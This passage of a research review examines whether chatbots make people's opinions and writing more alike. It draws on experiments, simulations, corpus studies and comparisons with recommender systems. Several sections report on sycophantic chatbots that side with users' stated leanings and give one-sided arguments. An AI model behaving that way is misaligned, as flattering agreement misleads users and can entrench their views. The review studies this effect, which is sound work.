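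Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed their arguments, supported them or gave both sides. Those with the opposing chatbot changed their opinions most but trusted it less. Those with the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language with the person they talked to next. A chatbot that reinforces opinions may therefore make later conversations friendlier without bringing the speakers' views closer together.

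However, people do not seem to want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. This is consistent with the results from Britain, because the ordinary chatbot already sided with the user most of the time.

There is also no clear trend in how sycophantic companies' chatbots are. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the main consumer models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment, and there was no significant trend after 2024. The messages contained no information about the user except a leaning. A chatbot with a profile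 or memory of its user may agree more readily, so this survey probably understates the sycophancy that some regular users encounter.

Disagreement can also reduce polarisation when it comes from an unexpected source. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot with a stated party identity. Polarisation fell after conversations with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, or one from the other party that agreed. The measures covered partisans' feelings about each other and their beliefs about how far apart the parties were, as well as their own positions, so the fall does not necessarily mean that opinions converged.

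### Simulations of group opinion

Nobody has followed the opinions of a whole population of chatbot users, so some researchers simulate one. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* published an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch, who concluded that chatbots would nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the analysis, describes its method in *UnHerd* (2026). Language models simulated the users, half of them with opinions taken from survey data, and discussed political subjects with the main chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each simulated user's new opinion as 80 per cent of the old one plus 20 per cent of the chatbot's response.

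This is the formula for convergence with $w$ set to 0.2. If a chatbot gives every user the same answer, the spread must fall by a fifth, whatever the answer is. If the chatbot's answers vary, the spread can rise only if those answers are more spread out than the users' opinions. The simulation can therefore show where the chatbots' answers lie, but the convergence it appears to find is an assumption of the formula.

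Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 per cent figure came from a study of models instructed to persuade, and that the analysis ignored sycophancy. The first objection is sound. The second is less damaging than it looks, because Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was sycophantic and still reduced the gap between opposing groups by about a fifth. That happens to match the assumed figure, but their result concerns decisions about money and effort. Experiments with standard chatbots on political topics have found no such convergence.

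Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played all the participants, in either groups of four similar members or mixed groups of seven. Over seven rounds, participants exchanged ratings and short explanations, remembering only the last four exchanges. In most versions, they also consulted an AI.

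An AI told to be neutral changed the average rating on a five-point scale by 0.069 points in mixed groups and 0.123 in like-minded ones. Grisold and Schneider explain that like-minded groups drift towards extremes on their own, and the neutral AI pulls them back. Instructions to agree or disagree had the largest effects when the AI also had a profile of the person, reaching 0.211 points for disagreement in mixed groups.

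The researchers present these results as hypotheses about people. Their main measure is the absolute change in a group's average, which does not show how much the members differ from one another or, on its own, whether the group became more moderate. If like-minded groups on opposite sides both moved towards the middle, the spread of opinion across the whole population would fall even if the spread within each group stayed the same. The changes were also small, and a language model playing a person may respond to arguments more readily than a person would.

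Another simulation shows that opinions can become more extreme as they converge. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), simulated users and a model repeatedly adopted each other's beliefs, and the diversity of viewpoints fell. On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the users began near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at around 0.9.

### When each hypothesis has support

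It is most plausible that people's opinions converge on the model's view when a system gives everyone the same one-sided material, especially while they are writing and not looking for bias. The experiments with biased assistants establish that such assistants pull users' opinions toward the view they favour, and the study in Britain suggests that the pull is stronger on people who oppose that view. There is no evidence that opinions become less spread out among people using an assistant as its developer released it.

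The evidence that chatbots move people's opinions towards the centre is strongest when people face an unfamiliar decision and the chatbot tells them something they had not considered. Even then, people may just be moving towards the model's usual answers, which happen to lie near the centre. To test this, researchers could choose questions on which the model's usual answer is far from the human average. If people still moved towards the human average, the model's usual answer could not be the reason.

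There is evidence that chatbots reinforce people's existing opinions when the chatbot is unusually sycophantic, when the user asks for one side, or when people can choose a chatbot that agrees with them. The evidence for ordinary chatbots is weak. The small rise in the spread of opinions in DeliberationBench could reflect reinforcement, but it could also reflect people changing their minds in unrelated ways.

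It is unclear whether these effects last. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who found that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This shows that a conversation can have a lasting influence when a model argues against a specific false belief. A change made during a few minutes of casual discussion is less certain to survive the next conversation with friends, or with a chatbot that takes the other side.

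The effect on a population also depends on how many people use chatbots in this way. Just after the British general election of July 2024, Luettgau and colleagues found that 9 per cent of eligible voters had used one for political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 54 per cent who had relied on television. If 9 per cent of people moved a fifth of the way towards the average opinion and nobody else changed, the standard deviation of the whole population's opinions would fall by 1.6 per cent. If half the population did so, it would fall by about 9 per cent. Chatbot use has grown a lot since 2024, so the 9 per cent usage figure is probably too low for today.

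## Do people who write and brainstorm with chatbots become more alike?

Their work becomes modestly more alike on average. In experiments, people who use AI produce stories and ideas that resemble one another more than those of people working alone. Large collections of writing have also become more uniform since ChatGPT appeared, although other causes may have contributed. It is much less certain that the people themselves come to think more alike.

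### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly, but these stories were more similar to one another.

An individual gain of this kind can be a collective loss. Suppose ten people each propose one product, and an idea that someone thinks up alone has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent. If a chatbot instead gives all ten the same idea, with a 20 per cent chance of success, each person's chance doubles but the group's falls to 20 per cent. Anyone who stopped using the chatbot would halve their own chance of success, so nobody has a reason to stop.

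The loss depends on how much the ideas overlap. If the chatbot gave the group five different ideas of the same quality, the chance of at least one success would be 67 per cent, slightly better than without the chatbot. Greater similarity therefore doesn't prove that a group is worse off, because that depends on the size of the effect.

### The average effect

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average increase in similarity at 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical piece of work made with AI is closer to other people's than about 63 per cent of the pieces made without it.

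Many of the 61 results come from the same studies, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the precision of the average. The researchers used a three-level model, which in its basic form describes result $i$ from study $j$ as

$$y_{ij}=\mu+u_j+v_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect, $u_j$ is how far the study differs from it, $v_{ij}$ is how far the result differs from others in the same study, and $e_{ij}$ is sampling error. The effect remained in sensitivity analyses. Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often, did not explain it, but checks for this bias are not very powerful with only 19 studies.

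The effect also varied with the task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. The researchers found no strong evidence that the effect differed among open-ended exercises, writing and visual art. Defined problems have fewer good solutions, so people who consult the same model may be more likely to reach the same solution.

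Experiments that only let people accept or reject AI suggestions may overstate how much AI makes their writing alike. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let half the participants in each experiment use GPT-5 mini however they liked. In one experiment 200 people wrote a short story, and in another 400 wrote a pitch for a camera.

Most people who had access to the AI asked it for at least one complete draft. The first drafts were on average 43 per cent more similar to one another, as measured by embeddings, than the texts people submitted. Many of the stories began with "I woke up in". People then rewrote the drafts or asked for changes, which restored much, but not all, of the variety. In 19 of 28 comparisons using embeddings, the final texts were still significantly more alike than those of people without AI. The story writers had planned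 their stories before they could use the AI, so the similarity did not depend on the AI supplying the initial idea.

### Writing since the release of ChatGPT

These experiments cover a few set tasks. To look for changes in everyday writing, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints. Including its other tests, the study covers more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026.

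The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity, including the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how much the scores varied each month from January 2018. A lower variance means that texts are more alike in complexity, though not necessarily in tone or subject. For month $m$, they modelled the variance as

$$v_m=b_0+b_1t_m+b_2L_m+b_3P_m$$

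where $t_m$ is time, $L_m$ is 0 before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 1 afterwards, and $P_m$ is the time since the launch. The coefficient $b_1$ gives the earlier trend, $b_2$ any sudden change at the launch and $b_3$ any change in the trend afterwards.

| Texts | Trend before launch | Sudden change at launch | Trend after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstracts | Falling | None detected | Falling faster |
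| Local news | Rising slightly | Fall | Falling |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Falling |

*Variance in writing complexity, from Sourati and colleagues.*

All three collections became more uniform after the launch, but the design can't show that AI was the cause. It assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without ChatGPT, so it attributes to ChatGPT the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as who posts on a site. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before the launch, though they did so nearly three times as fast afterwards. Local news became more uniform suddenly, which is hard to reconcile with reporters gradually adopting a new tool, and the data for it end only a year after the launch.

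Sourati and colleagues also used a detector to estimate the share of AI-written texts each month and tested whether this share helped to predict later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for local news. The Reddit result is fragile because each prediction drew on the previous 20 months and the data end two years after ChatGPT's launch, so only the last few months had 20 months of ChatGPT use before them.

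The evidence is stronger when researchers combine a before-and-after comparison with experiments. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 applicants to American universities before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, within each essay and between essays. In three controlled experiments, using AI produced the same two effects. An earlier version of the study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations. Other events could still have contributed to the change in essays, such as the Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, which gave some applicants new reasons to write about their background.

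Texts can become more alike even as each one uses more varied words. In Sourati and colleagues' data, average complexity rose while its variance fell. If all applicants start using a wider vocabulary, and their vocabularies are about equally wide, each essay becomes richer but the essays differ less. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), a study of 81,663 applications to one selective university, also found that essays' surface features converged after 2023.

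### What rewriting changes

To isolate the effect of AI editing, Sourati and colleagues gave 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release to GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3, with requests such as "Rephrase the following text". They report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 per cent, with exceptions such as a 23 per cent rise when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. All three models are now several generations old.

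Rewriting seemed to preserve meaning. In 87 per cent of cases, the embeddings of the original and the new version had a similarity above 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since contradictory sentences can score almost as high. But four of the researchers compared 20 pairs themselves and found almost no differences in content.

The Nature Asia press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) says the analysis of all 880,000 texts showed that styles converge without a change in overall meaning. But the finding about meaning comes only from the rewriting test, which covered about 10,400 texts. That test shows that a model asked to polish a finished text mostly keeps its content. The admissions essays suggest that ideas can still converge when people use AI earlier, to find or develop what they want to write.

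Style also contains clues about authors. The researchers trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from their original texts, then ran the classifiers on the rewritten versions. The F1 scores below combine how often a classifier's labels are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
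| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |

*From Sourati and colleagues.*

The classifiers were not much better than guessing on the original texts, so the small falls after rewriting removed 85 per cent of their advantage over guessing for age and between about a third and a half for the other traits. Some of this loss may come from the change in style, because a classifier trained on one style will do worse on another even if the clues survive in a different form. Training new classifiers on the rewritten texts would show how much information was lost.

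The researchers also report that rewriting erased known links between particular words and traits, but some of these links barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and the use of pronouns fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, but it was no longer statistically significant. Other links weakened substantially, such as the correlation between age and words about the future, which shrank from −0.09 to −0.04. Losing such clues would hamper psychologists who study language, but Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that it could also protect people from surveillance and discrimination.

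### Convergence on whose style?

If AI makes two groups write more alike, both groups may have changed, or only one. Suppose Indian writers average 2 on a scale of style and American writers average 8. The gap shrinks from 6 to 4 if each group moves one point towards the other, but also if the Indian writers move two points and the Americans stay where they are, so a similarity score would be the same in both cases.

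An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues found something close to the second case. When Indian and American participants wrote with AI suggestions, the Indians' texts moved towards an American style. Jo and Raghavan cite the experiment as evidence that AI text completion makes writing more alike. An Indian writer might welcome an American style in a letter to an American employer, but not in a description of a family festival, where it could lose the details that matter most.

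Other studies also suggest that writing converges in a particular direction. After GPT-3.5 rewrote speeches from the US Congress, classifiers more often labelled the speakers as Democrats, as men and as older. Moon and colleagues found that admissions essays changed most among minority applicants. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* found the largest changes among applicants with fee waivers and those the university rejected. These applicants' essays may have changed more because their writing had been further from AI's usual style, or because they used AI more.

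### After the AI is gone

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the similarity persists when people go back to working alone. For a week, 61 students did two creative tasks a day, such as listing unusual uses for an object. Half had ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. On those days, their ideas were better than the control group's but more alike, with average similarity about 0.13 higher on the unusual-uses task.

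The next day, when participants worked without ChatGPT, the gap on this task was 0.03. About a month after the experiment, when all participants listed uses for a sponge, it was 0.06 (0.39 compared with 0.33). Liu and colleagues conclude that the creative gain disappeared but the homogenisation lasted, though one of their tables still shows a small advantage in novelty at the final test.

The result at one month was highly significant (p ≤ 0.001), but the true uncertainty may be larger than this suggests. Jo and Raghavan point out that similarity scores are not independent when researchers compare each text with all the others, so standard tests make the results look too certain. The study also used only one object and about 30 people per group, which is a narrow basis for a claim about lasting effects.

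A larger study tested people after a much shorter break. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,100 participants in total. In one, people listed uses for three objects in turn. For each object, some received seven ideas from GPT-4o, some received seven strategies for finding ideas, and others had no help. After a one-minute game of Snake, everyone listed uses for a new object without help.

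Earlier help did not make people more original or productive, and in some cases their ideas were less original and less varied. The homogenisation that persisted came from the strategies. This is plausible because people can apply a strategy to any object, whereas an idea for using a tyre helps little with a bottle. A human teacher might have a similar effect by teaching everyone the same strategies, but the experiment had no such group.

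de Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of persistence when they pooled the studies that tested people on a new task afterwards. There were few such studies, and the researchers regard the result as preliminary. None of this shows what happens to someone who writes with a chatbot every day for a year and then stops.

### From similar texts to similar minds

The broadest version of the concern is that chatbots reduce *cognitive diversity*, the variety of ways in which people reason and see the world. Zhivar Sourati, Morteza Dehghani and Alireza Ziabari make this argument in an opinion paper that *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in March 2026. As Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, summarises it, the paper cites studies showing that:

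- models' writing is less varied than people's and tends to reflect the language and values of rich Western societies;
- individuals often produce more ideas with a model, but groups using models produce fewer and less creative ideas than groups that simply pool their own;
- people's opinions move towards those of a biased model they have used.

The researchers predict that homogenisation, if it continues, will reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt. They expect it to affect people who don't use chatbots too, because they will feel pressure to write and reason like those around them. They also argue that models favour step-by-step reasoning over more intuitive approaches, which are sometimes more efficient.

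These predictions are reasonable, but the cited findings don't establish them. We can't infer much about how users reason on their own from a model's preference for explicit steps. Similar essays also don't show that their writers think alike, since someone with unconventional views can hand in a conventional essay. To test the claim about reasoning, researchers could give people problems that can be solved in several ways and see whether regular chatbot users come to rely on fewer methods over time.

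Evidence of an effect on non-users is also lacking. Local news became more uniform, but the estimated use of AI did not predict the change. Sourati and colleagues suggest that journalists may be imitating AI-influenced writing without using AI, but a cause unrelated to AI would explain the result equally well.

### Will people try to be different?

One objection is that people value distinctiveness, so writers have a reason to avoid an AI style if readers come to recognise and dislike it. Jo and Raghavan tested part of this objection by varying how participants could earn a bonus. Some had to write text that was among the most original, while others had to meet a standard of quality.

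Among people with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied camera pitches than those rewarded for quality on six of seven embedding measures. The story experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. The median share of pitch text that came from the AI was 67 per cent with the originality reward and 87 per cent with the quality reward, so people rewarded for originality still used the AI but kept less of what it wrote. Their texts were still less varied than those of people without AI, and their technical quality was somewhat lower.

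Of the two rewards, only the originality bonus depended on beating other people, so competition may explain part of the effect. People who had used AI more for writing tended to keep more of its text, so experience with AI did not seem to teach them to avoid its style.

University admissions are a harder test of the reply, since Jo and Raghavan themselves use them as an example of a setting in which people should want to stand out. Yet Moon and colleagues found that applicants' ideas converged. Wanting to be different may have limited the convergence, but it did not prevent it. One reason may be that readers don't penalise similar ideas. Raters judged the essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, even when they considered many essays together, because they responded to the varied vocabulary and gave less weight to the similarity of the ideas. Applicants who can't see one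 another's essays are even less likely to notice that their ideas are common.

The reply also assumes that people still do a substantial part of the work. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most experiments treat AI as an assistant to a human writer, although current systems can do much of a writing task themselves. Researchers have rarely tested at what stage a person must contribute for their ideas to survive the AI's later revisions.

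## How do the effects compare with those of recommender systems?

Recommender systems, like chatbots, can narrow what people choose, but two decades of research do not support the strongest version of the filter-bubble hypothesis, which Eli Pariser popularised in 2011. He warned that personalised filtering would cut people off from anything outside their existing tastes and views. In experiments, personalised recommendations have narrowed what people consume in some settings but not others, and changes to political feeds have affected what people see more than what they think. Some of these findings also apply to chatbots, although a chatbot can do things a ranked list can't, such as argue for its suggestions.

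A recommender system learns from what people click, watch, buy or rate. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) describes two basic kinds. A content-based system suggests items similar to those the user already liked, such as another western by the same director. A collaborative filter finds people with similar histories and suggests what they chose, so it can recommend a film without any information about the plot. Large platforms typically combine many such signals in a model that estimates how likely the user is to click on or finish each item, then rank the items by that estimate. What the user does next becomes data for later rankings.

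### Films, podcasts and shopping

Some early writers expected recommender systems to lead people from hits to obscure works they would enjoy, while others expected the hits to get bigger. Fleder and Hosanagar showed that both could happen at once. They simulated 50 consumers choosing among 50 products for 200 rounds without recommendations, then 200 rounds with them. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales.

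| Recommender | Gini coefficient, before → after | Different products bought per person, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard collaborative filter | 0.72 → 0.81 | 1.67 → 1.47 |
| Collaborative filter that gives popular products less weight | 0.72 → 0.74 | 1.67 → 1.83 |

*Averages over 1,000 simulations, from Fleder and Hosanagar.*

With the standard filter, each person bought fewer different products and total sales became more concentrated. With the second filter, each person bought a wider range of products, but total sales still became slightly more concentrated because people were discovering products that others had already bought. Both filters rely on past sales, so they can't recommend a product that nobody has bought, even if a user would like it.

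The result depends on the baseline. A list of the five best-selling products raised the Gini coefficient to 0.85, so a shop that replaced such a list with either filter would make its sales less concentrated. The result also depends on how strongly recommendations influence people. When recommendations only told consumers that a product existed, the coefficient rose by about 1.4 per cent with the standard filter and fell by about as much with the other. The more a recommendation also increased a product's appeal, the more concentrated sales became.

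Experiments with real shoppers have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two by Matt and colleagues, who randomly assigned users of an online music store to different recommenders. In the first, every type except the content-based one made sales more diverse than no recommender did. In the second, the collaborative filter made total sales less diverse, and only random recommendations increased diversity.

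*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports another large experiment, run on Spotify in 2019 with 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, all of them saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. One group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country. The other saw podcasts that a neural network predicted they would follow, based on their music history and demographic details.

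Personalisation increased the number of podcasts played per user by 28.9 per cent. Among people who listened to any, the entropy of their podcast categories was 11.5 per cent lower, so each listener's range was narrower. To measure how much listeners differed from one another, the researchers used

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[1-\cos(\Gamma_j,\bar\Gamma)\bigr]^2$$

where $\Gamma_j$ is the list of shares that each category has in person $j$'s listening, and $\bar\Gamma$ is the average of these lists over all $n$ listeners. The score is zero if everyone listens to the same mix. It was 6.0 per cent higher with personalised suggestions (0.753 compared with 0.710). Personalisation therefore reduced breadth and increased distinctiveness.

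Personalisation also led more people to try podcasts, and these extra listeners might have had narrower tastes to begin with. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect for people who would have listened whichever suggestions they saw, and found almost the same fall in entropy, 11.3 per cent. Averaging over all users would have shown a rise of 21.2 per cent, because someone who listens to nothing has an entropy of zero and personalisation left fewer such people.

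The narrowing was greatest on the home screen, where the suggestions appeared. Entropy was 17.7 per cent lower there and 3.3 per cent lower for podcasts that people found elsewhere in the app. Once the experiment ended, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and some disappeared. Two weeks of personalised suggestions evidently did not narrow people's habits for long, though years of them might. The experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, so it doesn't show how either group would have listened without suggestions.

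*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity*, a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), found roughly the opposite. As Holtz and colleagues summarise, introducing a recommender left the variety of each person's purchases unchanged or slightly higher, but made total sales more concentrated. A third field experiment, by Claussen and others, found, as the Spotify experiment did, that personalisation narrows individual consumption. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in algorithms, settings and measures could all explain the disagreement. They counted categories of podcast, while Lee and Hosanagar counted sales of products, and a person can buy many products from a single category.

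These experiments provide little evidence about gradual narrowing, which the filter-bubble hypothesis predicts. *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, 2014) looked for it in the long-term records of MovieLens, a site where people rate films and get recommendations. The researchers divided each user's history into blocks of ten ratings, leaving out the first three months, and measured how similar in content the films in each block were. They compared people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who had never taken any.

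The films that MovieLens recommended became less varied over time, as did the films that people rated. However, the range of films narrowed less for people who followed recommendations than for those who ignored them. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is a natural part of developing tastes and that recommenders may slow it. The first conclusion fits the data well, since the range narrowed even for people who ignored the recommendations. The second is less certain, because users chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more adventurous anyway.

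### Political videos and feeds

People have worried most about filter bubbles in politics, particularly on YouTube. Researchers have found it hard to separate what YouTube's algorithm promotes from what viewers want. Records of what people watched don't show what YouTube recommended to them. Audits, in which automated accounts follow recommendations, show what YouTube recommends but not what a real person would have watched without those recommendations.

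Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two methods. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American internet users, 93 with substantial far-right content and 32 almost entirely centrist. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three played only recommended videos. One chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

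On average, the bots that followed recommendations saw less partisan videos than the real person had chosen. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The recommendations also did not become more extreme the longer a bot followed them. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions had nearly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but they stayed on the homepage for longer.

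This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations were leading typical viewers to extremism in 2021 and 2022. But it may overstate how much the recommendations moderate what people watch. The researchers classified people by all 120 videos in their histories, so the far-right group includes, by definition, people who kept watching far-right videos in the second half. Earlier recommendations, including those from before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, may also have helped form these people's tastes.

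Some audits have found that recommendations are slanted. Haroon and others used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos (cited in Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*). This does not contradict the bot experiment, because slanted recommendations can still be less slanted than what the same viewers would pick for themselves.

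*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, on whether slanted recommendations change opinions. The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four suggestions. For some people, most suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others they were evenly balanced. The slant changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had limited effects on their attitudes.

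Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments therefore can't show what happens after months of slanted videos, or to a small group of unusually susceptible viewers.

Two experiments during the 2020 American election lasted much longer. For three months, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources and found no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes.

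Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down people's feeds for ten days. This changed participants' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Opinions became more conservative among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, but did not shift back among people who switched away from it, partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see in the chronological feed.

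The last result makes the 2020 findings less reassuring. If an algorithm affects people mainly through the accounts they come to follow, turning it off for three months will not undo its earlier effects. Still, the algorithm on X shifted opinions in one direction, and the experiment found no significant effect on hostility between the parties. This is evidence that an algorithm can influence opinion, but not that it confines each user to the views they already hold.

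### A point-by-point comparison

A chatbot differs from a recommender in several ways that could make narrowing stronger or weaker.

| | Recommender system | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How many options are visible? | Often dozens, and the user can scroll for more | Usually one answer or a short list, unless the user asks for more |
| Can users see the filtering? | Partly: a page of items is recognisably a selection | Rarely: the answer doesn't show what it omits or which memory affected it |
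| What do developers optimise? | Mostly predicted behaviour, such as clicks, viewing or purchases | Prediction of text, then ratings and automatic checks of answers |
| Does it argue for its choice? | Seldom, beyond a title, a picture and a label | Often, and it can answer objections |
| Does one system serve everyone? | Each platform has its own, and rankings differ between users | A few models serve most people on most subjects, and give similar answers unless they have information about the user |
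| Can researchers observe what people see? | Only with difficulty, through bots, volunteers or the platform | Easily for generic answers, but hardly at all for personalised ones |

The number of visible options may matter more than their order. Order barely affected people's choices when Matz and colleagues let them see a whole catalogue. YouTube's sidebar showed the bots about 30 videos at each step, so even a viewer with a slanted list could see alternatives. Someone who receives three film titles in a chat sees others only if they think to ask.

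Chatbots have an advantage over recommenders in one respect, which is what developers optimise them for. The suggestions in the Spotify experiment aimed only to increase podcast listening, and Holtz and colleagues argue that this aim created a trade-off between engagement and diversity. Training a chatbot on ratings of single answers does not directly reward it for keeping someone listening to true crime. But human ratings can reward familiar and agreeable answers, and a company could also train its chatbot to maximise use. Recommenders' objectives are no clearer to outsiders than those of chatbots. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) note that they could not observe the objectives of YouTube's system.

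A chatbot's arguments could narrow or widen what people choose. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, sales became more concentrated as recommendations became more persuasive, so a chatbot that explains why everyone should see the same film could have a larger effect than a recommender that only displays the film's poster. It could equally argue for something unfamiliar. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations*, gave 100 people lists of 12 films, half from genres they liked and half from genres they did not. For some participants, a single AI agent similar to them explained the films. Others had three agents, each resembling them in a different way, such as age and gender or taste in films. With three agents, participants found the films more novel and scored higher on a diversity measure based on Shannon entropy,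 although the make-up of the lists was the same. Both groups received explanations, so the study doesn't show how explanations compare with none.

Sharing a model creates a greater risk of homogenisation with language models than with recommenders. A collaborative filter learns from the people on its own platform and, as Fleder and Hosanagar point out, in effect recommends the best-sellers within each group of similar users. Fans of Polish jazz can lead one another to records few other people know. A language model has no such groups to learn from unless a developer connects it to behavioural data. Its training text may cover Polish jazz in detail, but the model has to infer from the conversation that the user would like the music.

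Researchers can easily collect generic chatbot answers in bulk, but recommendations are harder to observe. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had to replay people's viewing with automated accounts to find out what YouTube recommended, because the original records showed only the pages visited. This difference explains why chatbot research has so many measurements of answers, while the best evidence on recommenders is about what people did. As chatbots use more private history, their suggestions will become as hard for outsiders to observe as feeds have been.

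### Language models and recommenders on the same data

In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) directly compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a dozen conventional recommenders, using the same users and catalogue for both kinds of system. The three public datasets covered books that people liked on Facebook, artists from the music service Last.fm, and films from MovieLens. The researchers gave each GPT model each user's history, asked for 50 recommendations, and compared the first ten with those of the conventional recommenders.

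| | GPT-4 | Collaborative filter | Content-based system | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of catalogue recommended to anyone** | | | | |
| Books | 45% | 85% | 68% | 1% |
| Music | 63% | 55% | 61% | 2% |
| Films | 30% | 40% | 24% | 2% |
| **Average popularity of recommended items** | | | | |
| Books | 40 | 44 | 7 | 138 |
| Music | 102 | 153 | 135 | 348 |
| Films | 96 | 100 | 127 | 182 |

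*From Di Palma and colleagues. Popularity is the number of users in the training data who had chosen the item. The collaborative and content-based systems are the most accurate of their kind on each dataset.*

GPT-4 was not consistently narrower than the conventional systems. It covered more of the music catalogue than either of the systems shown, but much less of the book catalogue. In all three datasets, its recommendations were less popular on average than those of the best collaborative filter, though the difference was small for books and films. A language model with a good record of someone's tastes therefore doesn't simply recommend the most popular items.

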